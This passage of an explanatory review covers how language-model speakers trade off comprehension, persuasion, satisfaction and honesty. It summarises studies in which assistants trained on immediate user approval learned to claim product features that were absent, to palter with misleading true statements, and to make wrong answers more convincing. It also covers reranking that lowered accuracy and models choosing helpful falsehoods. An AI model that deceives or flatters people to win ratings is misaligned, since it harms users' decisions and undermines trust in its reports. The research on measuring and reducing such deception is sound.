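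In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate conversations between a simulated user and an assistant that knows the user's unspoken beliefs and goals. They then train an ordinary assistant to give the same replies without that knowledge. This raised scores for following users' preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark, again without a test on real users.

A simulator can rank assistants usefully without being realistic in every respect. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests assistants that watch and advise someone cooking in a simulated kitchen. Its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of assistants 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the simulated cooks spoke to their assistants much more often than people did, possibly because the program repeatedly gave them the option to speak.

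## Evidence on being understood, being believed and being right

A listener model predicts how an utterance will affect the listener. A speaker can aim for the listener to understand the utterance (comprehension), believe it (acceptance) or be pleased with it (satisfaction). The difference matters when people ask questions they cannot answer themselves, but hardly matters in a reference game, where a listener who understands the description has no reason to doubt it.

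Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks about a particular set. The speaker is fairly sure, correctly, that the set is only 4K, and can choose between a true, hedged reply and a false, confident one. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted effect on the shopper | "I think this one is only 4K" | "Yes, this one is 8K" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of grasping that the set is probably 4K | 0.95 | 0.01 |
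| Confidence that the reply is true | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Rating of the reply, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Ranking by comprehension selects the true reply, but ranking by acceptance or satisfaction selects the false one. Acceptance and satisfaction can also conflict. The shopper might believe a firm "No, this one is only 4K" as readily as the false reply but rate it lower because it is bad news.

Ranking the replies by comprehension favours the true one here only because the speaker had chosen a true meaning to convey before comparing them. If the listener model instead scored how clearly each reply conveys its own content, the false reply would score at least as high.

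RSA can represent satisfaction too. Scontras and colleagues describe a speaker whose utility includes a social term:

U_social(u) = Σ L₀(s | u) · V(s)

V(s) is how much the listener would like s to be true. The sum runs over the states the listener considers possible after hearing u, so it depends on what the listener believes and not on which state is real. A speaker that maximised this term alone would tell people their haircuts look wonderful even when they look bad.

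### Ranking replies by persuasiveness

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested ranking by acceptance with human listeners. UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 0 to 100 scale before and after. In some conversations, the model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the reply it rated most persuasive.

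For two open models, reranking increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It raised the smaller model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9. For commercial models, the average gain in persuasive effect was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which would give the ranker less to choose from.

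The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the gain in persuasiveness. Persuasive replies contained more factual claims, whether or not these were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became 2.5 points less accurate but no more persuasive. The test was weak because accuracy changed so little, but it suggests that a persuasive speaker could avoid false claims and lose little persuasiveness.

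### Being believed only when right

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a speaker to make its right answers convincing and its wrong ones unconvincing. The researchers drew ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from the language model Mistral-7B. The same model, acting as the listener, gave the probability that it would accept each response. They told the listener to ignore what it already knew and deleted the answer itself from each response, so that it had to judge how confident the rest sounded. A response counted as accepted if this probability was above the median, 0.66.

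They then ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

Any two answers with different ranks can serve as a training example. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 13,785 such pairs, divided equally among the five possible combinations. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

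One combination ranks a wrong answer above a right one when the listener rejects both, so training might have encouraged errors. It had no such effect on Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% before training and 60% after.

Five people then judged answers to 100 trivia questions as if the answers came from a teammate. The table leaves out questions they already knew the answer to.

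| Replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong or missing answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many right ones. The model had learned to hedge when it was likely to be wrong, and it sometimes replied that it didn't know, even though every training example contained an answer.

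The human test compared the trained model only with the original, so it cannot separate the effect of the listener from that of training on correctness. The tests with the model listener can separate these effects because they also include a speaker trained to prefer right answers to wrong ones without regard to the listener. The separation column below gives the chance that the listener scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

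| Speaker | Separation | Accepted answers that were right | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 56% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on correctness | 58% | 63% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with the listener | 74% | 69% | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B chat | 59% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Llama3-8B chat, trained on correctness | 71% | 70% | 9.4% |
| Llama3-8B chat, trained with the listener | 72% | 70% | 8.5% |

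Training with the listener made a large difference for Mistral-7B. For the chat version of Llama3-8B, training on correctness alone did about as well on both measures of calibration, but training with the listener kept right answers more convincing. The listener accepted 83% of them, compared with 56% after training on correctness alone.

After training, Mistral-7B left a quarter of the questions unanswered. The original model had answered 33% of those questions correctly, so for every 100 questions, training removed about 8 right answers and about 17 wrong ones. A user who would have believed all of those answers is better off without them if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, training raised the model's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55 and lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90.

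The training also rewarded anything that made a right answer convincing. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model gave its confidence as 100% and its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A listener would probably believe this reply but dislike it. More seriously, only the short final answer had to be correct. Language models often support an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen the film in a cinema, and the ranking does not penalise such a detail if the answer is right.

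Accepting or rejecting a short answer is a crude measure of what a reader learns from a longer text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) asks readers to make forecasts after reading a passage, and counts the writer as calibrated if the readers' forecasts are calibrated. This definition also covers passages that answer no single question.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) applies similar training to a speaker that explains a classifier's predictions. In each round, the program ranks several explanations from the current speaker, trains the speaker on every pair of them, and then updates the listener. The ranking takes into account whether an explanation is faithful to the facts about the input, which should make it harder for the speaker and listener to develop a private code.

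### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

A rating given at the end of a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the reply itself can change that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the value of a reply as the user sees it from its value once the outcome is known. In simplified form, these are

foresight value = Σ b(s | u) · U(a, s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

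Here, a is the user's action after hearing u, and U(a, s) is how well that action turns out in state s. The user's beliefs after the reply are b(s | u), and the speaker can raise the foresight value by making them too optimistic. The speaker cannot change P(s), because it comes from a simulation of the world that does not take the reply as input.

In the television example, let a suitable purchase be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. After the false reply, the shopper gives 8K a probability of 0.85 and expects 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 from buying. After the hedged reply, the shopper gives it 0.40, expects −0.20 from buying and so buys nothing. The false reply therefore ranks first in foresight, by 0.70 to 0. In hindsight it is worth −1 because it leads to an unsuitable purchase, so the hedged reply ranks first.

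Liang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants, using another language model as the customer and judge. For one copy, the judge compared conversations before learning how the purchase had turned out; for the other, it compared them after learning whether the item met the customer's requirement. They then had 200 people shop for an item that met an assigned requirement, half with each assistant. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the item was suitable.

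| Result with people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. But people who used the first assistant scored, on average, below the 0 they would have got by buying nothing. The regret rate is how often buyers chose to return the item.

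The study is good evidence of how the two assistants affected people's decisions, but weaker evidence about training on real users' ratings, because both assistants learned from simulated ratings. Simulated ratings can be too generous even without this problem. The consequences were also easy to work out because a table listed every product's features. No such table exists for advice about a career or an illness, and people find out much sooner that they bought the wrong product than that they chose the wrong career.

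In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on immediate satisfaction changed what an assistant told shoppers. When the product information showed that an item lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed the item had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the information did not cover the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

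Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that training had weakened the link between these probabilities and the assistant's claims much more than it had damaged the probabilities themselves, so the assistant had not simply become confused about the products. The problem extends beyond shopping. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them.

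### Honesty against helpfulness

In the shopping study the truthful reply was also the one that helped. Sometimes a false statement helps more, as when someone rounds the time to the nearest five minutes. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, measured how language models make this trade-off, using an RSA speaker with the utility

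U(u) = λ · U_helpful(u) + (1 − λ) · U_honest(u)

Honesty is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average value of what the listener chooses after hearing the utterance. The speaker's choice of utterance depends only on honesty at λ = 0 and only on helpfulness at λ = 1.

The model plays a guide to tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. Only the guide knows these values. In a simplified case, a tourist must choose between a spotted blue mushroom worth −1 (blue is −2 and spots are +1) and a plain red one worth 0. The tourist assumes that any feature the guide doesn't mention is worth 0.

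| Guide's statement | Honesty | Tourist's choice | Helpfulness | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spots are +1" | 1 | Blue | −1 | 1 − 2λ |
| "Red is +1" | −1 | Red | 0 | λ − 1 |
| "Blue is −2" | 1 | Red | 0 | 1 − λ |

If the guide can choose only between the first two statements, the false one ranks higher when λ is above 2/3. Adding the third statement removes the conflict, because it is true and leads to the better mushroom. A speaker may therefore seem to have to choose between honesty and helpfulness only because it has too few candidate statements.

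Liu and colleagues first had models choose among 30 statements. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always chose a true statement, and usually a helpful one. Asking models to reason step by step made most of the weaker ones more helpful but often less truthful. For Mixtral Instruct, the estimated λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

In the second experiment, the model could either make or withhold one statement at a time. Many of the statements were either false but helpful or true but unhelpful. People were willing to make false statements if they helped enough. GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step, did not make them by default. When told to be helpful, it made some, though fewer than people did. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones behave.

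Training on human feedback made both open models in the first experiment more honest and more helpful, the opposite of what happened to the shopping assistant. One likely reason is that the shopping assistant earned higher ratings by making claims the judge could not check before rating, while general feedback training covers many questions on which raters can recognise a false answer.

### Ranking only what the speaker believes

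With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a lie whenever λ is above 0. A stricter rule removes the statements that the speaker doesn't believe and ranks the rest:

choose the u with the highest L(goal | u) among candidates with B(u) ≥ θ

B(u) is the probability the speaker gives to u being true, and θ is the minimum probability it requires. The goal can be any of the three effects. In the television example, a speaker that gives a probability of 0.1 to the television being 8K would discard "Yes, this one is 8K" however much the shopper would like that answer.

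Both parts of the rule are necessary. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) describes a speaker that picks at random from the sentences it believes, and notes that people are generally more informative than that. Limiting a speaker to sentences it believes guarantees that it is honest, but it can still be mistaken.

Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no belief helps when the speaker doesn't know the answer. The logical model of honesty in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) treats a claim as false if the speaker's beliefs don't support it, so it cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its denial. With probabilities, such a speaker might give 0.5 to each. A threshold of 0.9 then excludes both "It is 8K" and "It isn't 8K" but allows "The listing doesn't say". The satisfaction-trained assistant made unsupported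 claims most often in this situation.

A base speaker that seldom lies provides an informal version of the filter. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used simulated audiences to choose speeches and dating profiles. The audiences ranked messages only by whether they would achieve the speaker's goal. This ranking would not have excluded lies, but GPT-4, which wrote the candidates, tended to avoid suggesting them.

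An explicit filter will miss some false statements, and a longer list of candidates is more likely to contain one that it missed, just as it is more likely to contain overrated gibberish. If listeners find that false statement more attractive than the true ones, as in the television example, it will often rank first.

The main objection to the rule is that true statements can mislead, and a filter that checks each sentence for truth would let them through. Liang and colleagues call the deliberate use of such statements paltering, and give the example of an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Before the shopping assistant was trained on satisfaction, its paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the shopper's decision, on the scale from −1 to 1. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than the 0.53 for unsupported claims.

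A listener model can detect the problem because it predicts what the listener will believe, not just whether the words are true. In one task in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model tries to persuade another, playing a buyer, to view a house. After each message, a listener model estimates the buyer's beliefs about the house. The distance between these beliefs and the facts, called belief misalignment, matched people's judgements of deception more closely than four existing measures, including counts of false statements. Training models to reduce it cut deceptive behaviour by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

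A measure that adds up the errors in several beliefs can miss that one of them has become less accurate. Suppose the fund has had strong returns and is high-risk, and an investor initially gives each fact a probability of 0.5. The adviser's sentence moves these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.30. The total distance from the truth falls from 1.0 to 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75, so the sentence counts as informative, although the investor's belief about risk is now less accurate. A ranker using this total would still rank "strong returns, but high risk" higher if it were on the list, since that sentence might bring the total down to 0.1.

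Weighting the facts by their importance to the listener's decision would help to catch the misleading sentence. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) describes a speaker that does something similar by choosing the utterance whose effect on the listener's beliefs leads to the best decisions. The paper also describes a speaker that only tries to get the listener to take a particular action. That goal doesn't protect the listener from being misled if the speaker is a salesman who wants them to buy the fund.

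The listener model must also predict how people interpret silence. In the formal model that Abdulhai and colleagues use, the listener assumes that each stated fact is probably true, but updates its beliefs only on stated facts. An investor who followed this rule would leave the probability of high risk at 0.5 after hearing about the returns. A trusting investor might take the adviser's silence about risk as reassurance, while a suspicious one might take it as a warning.
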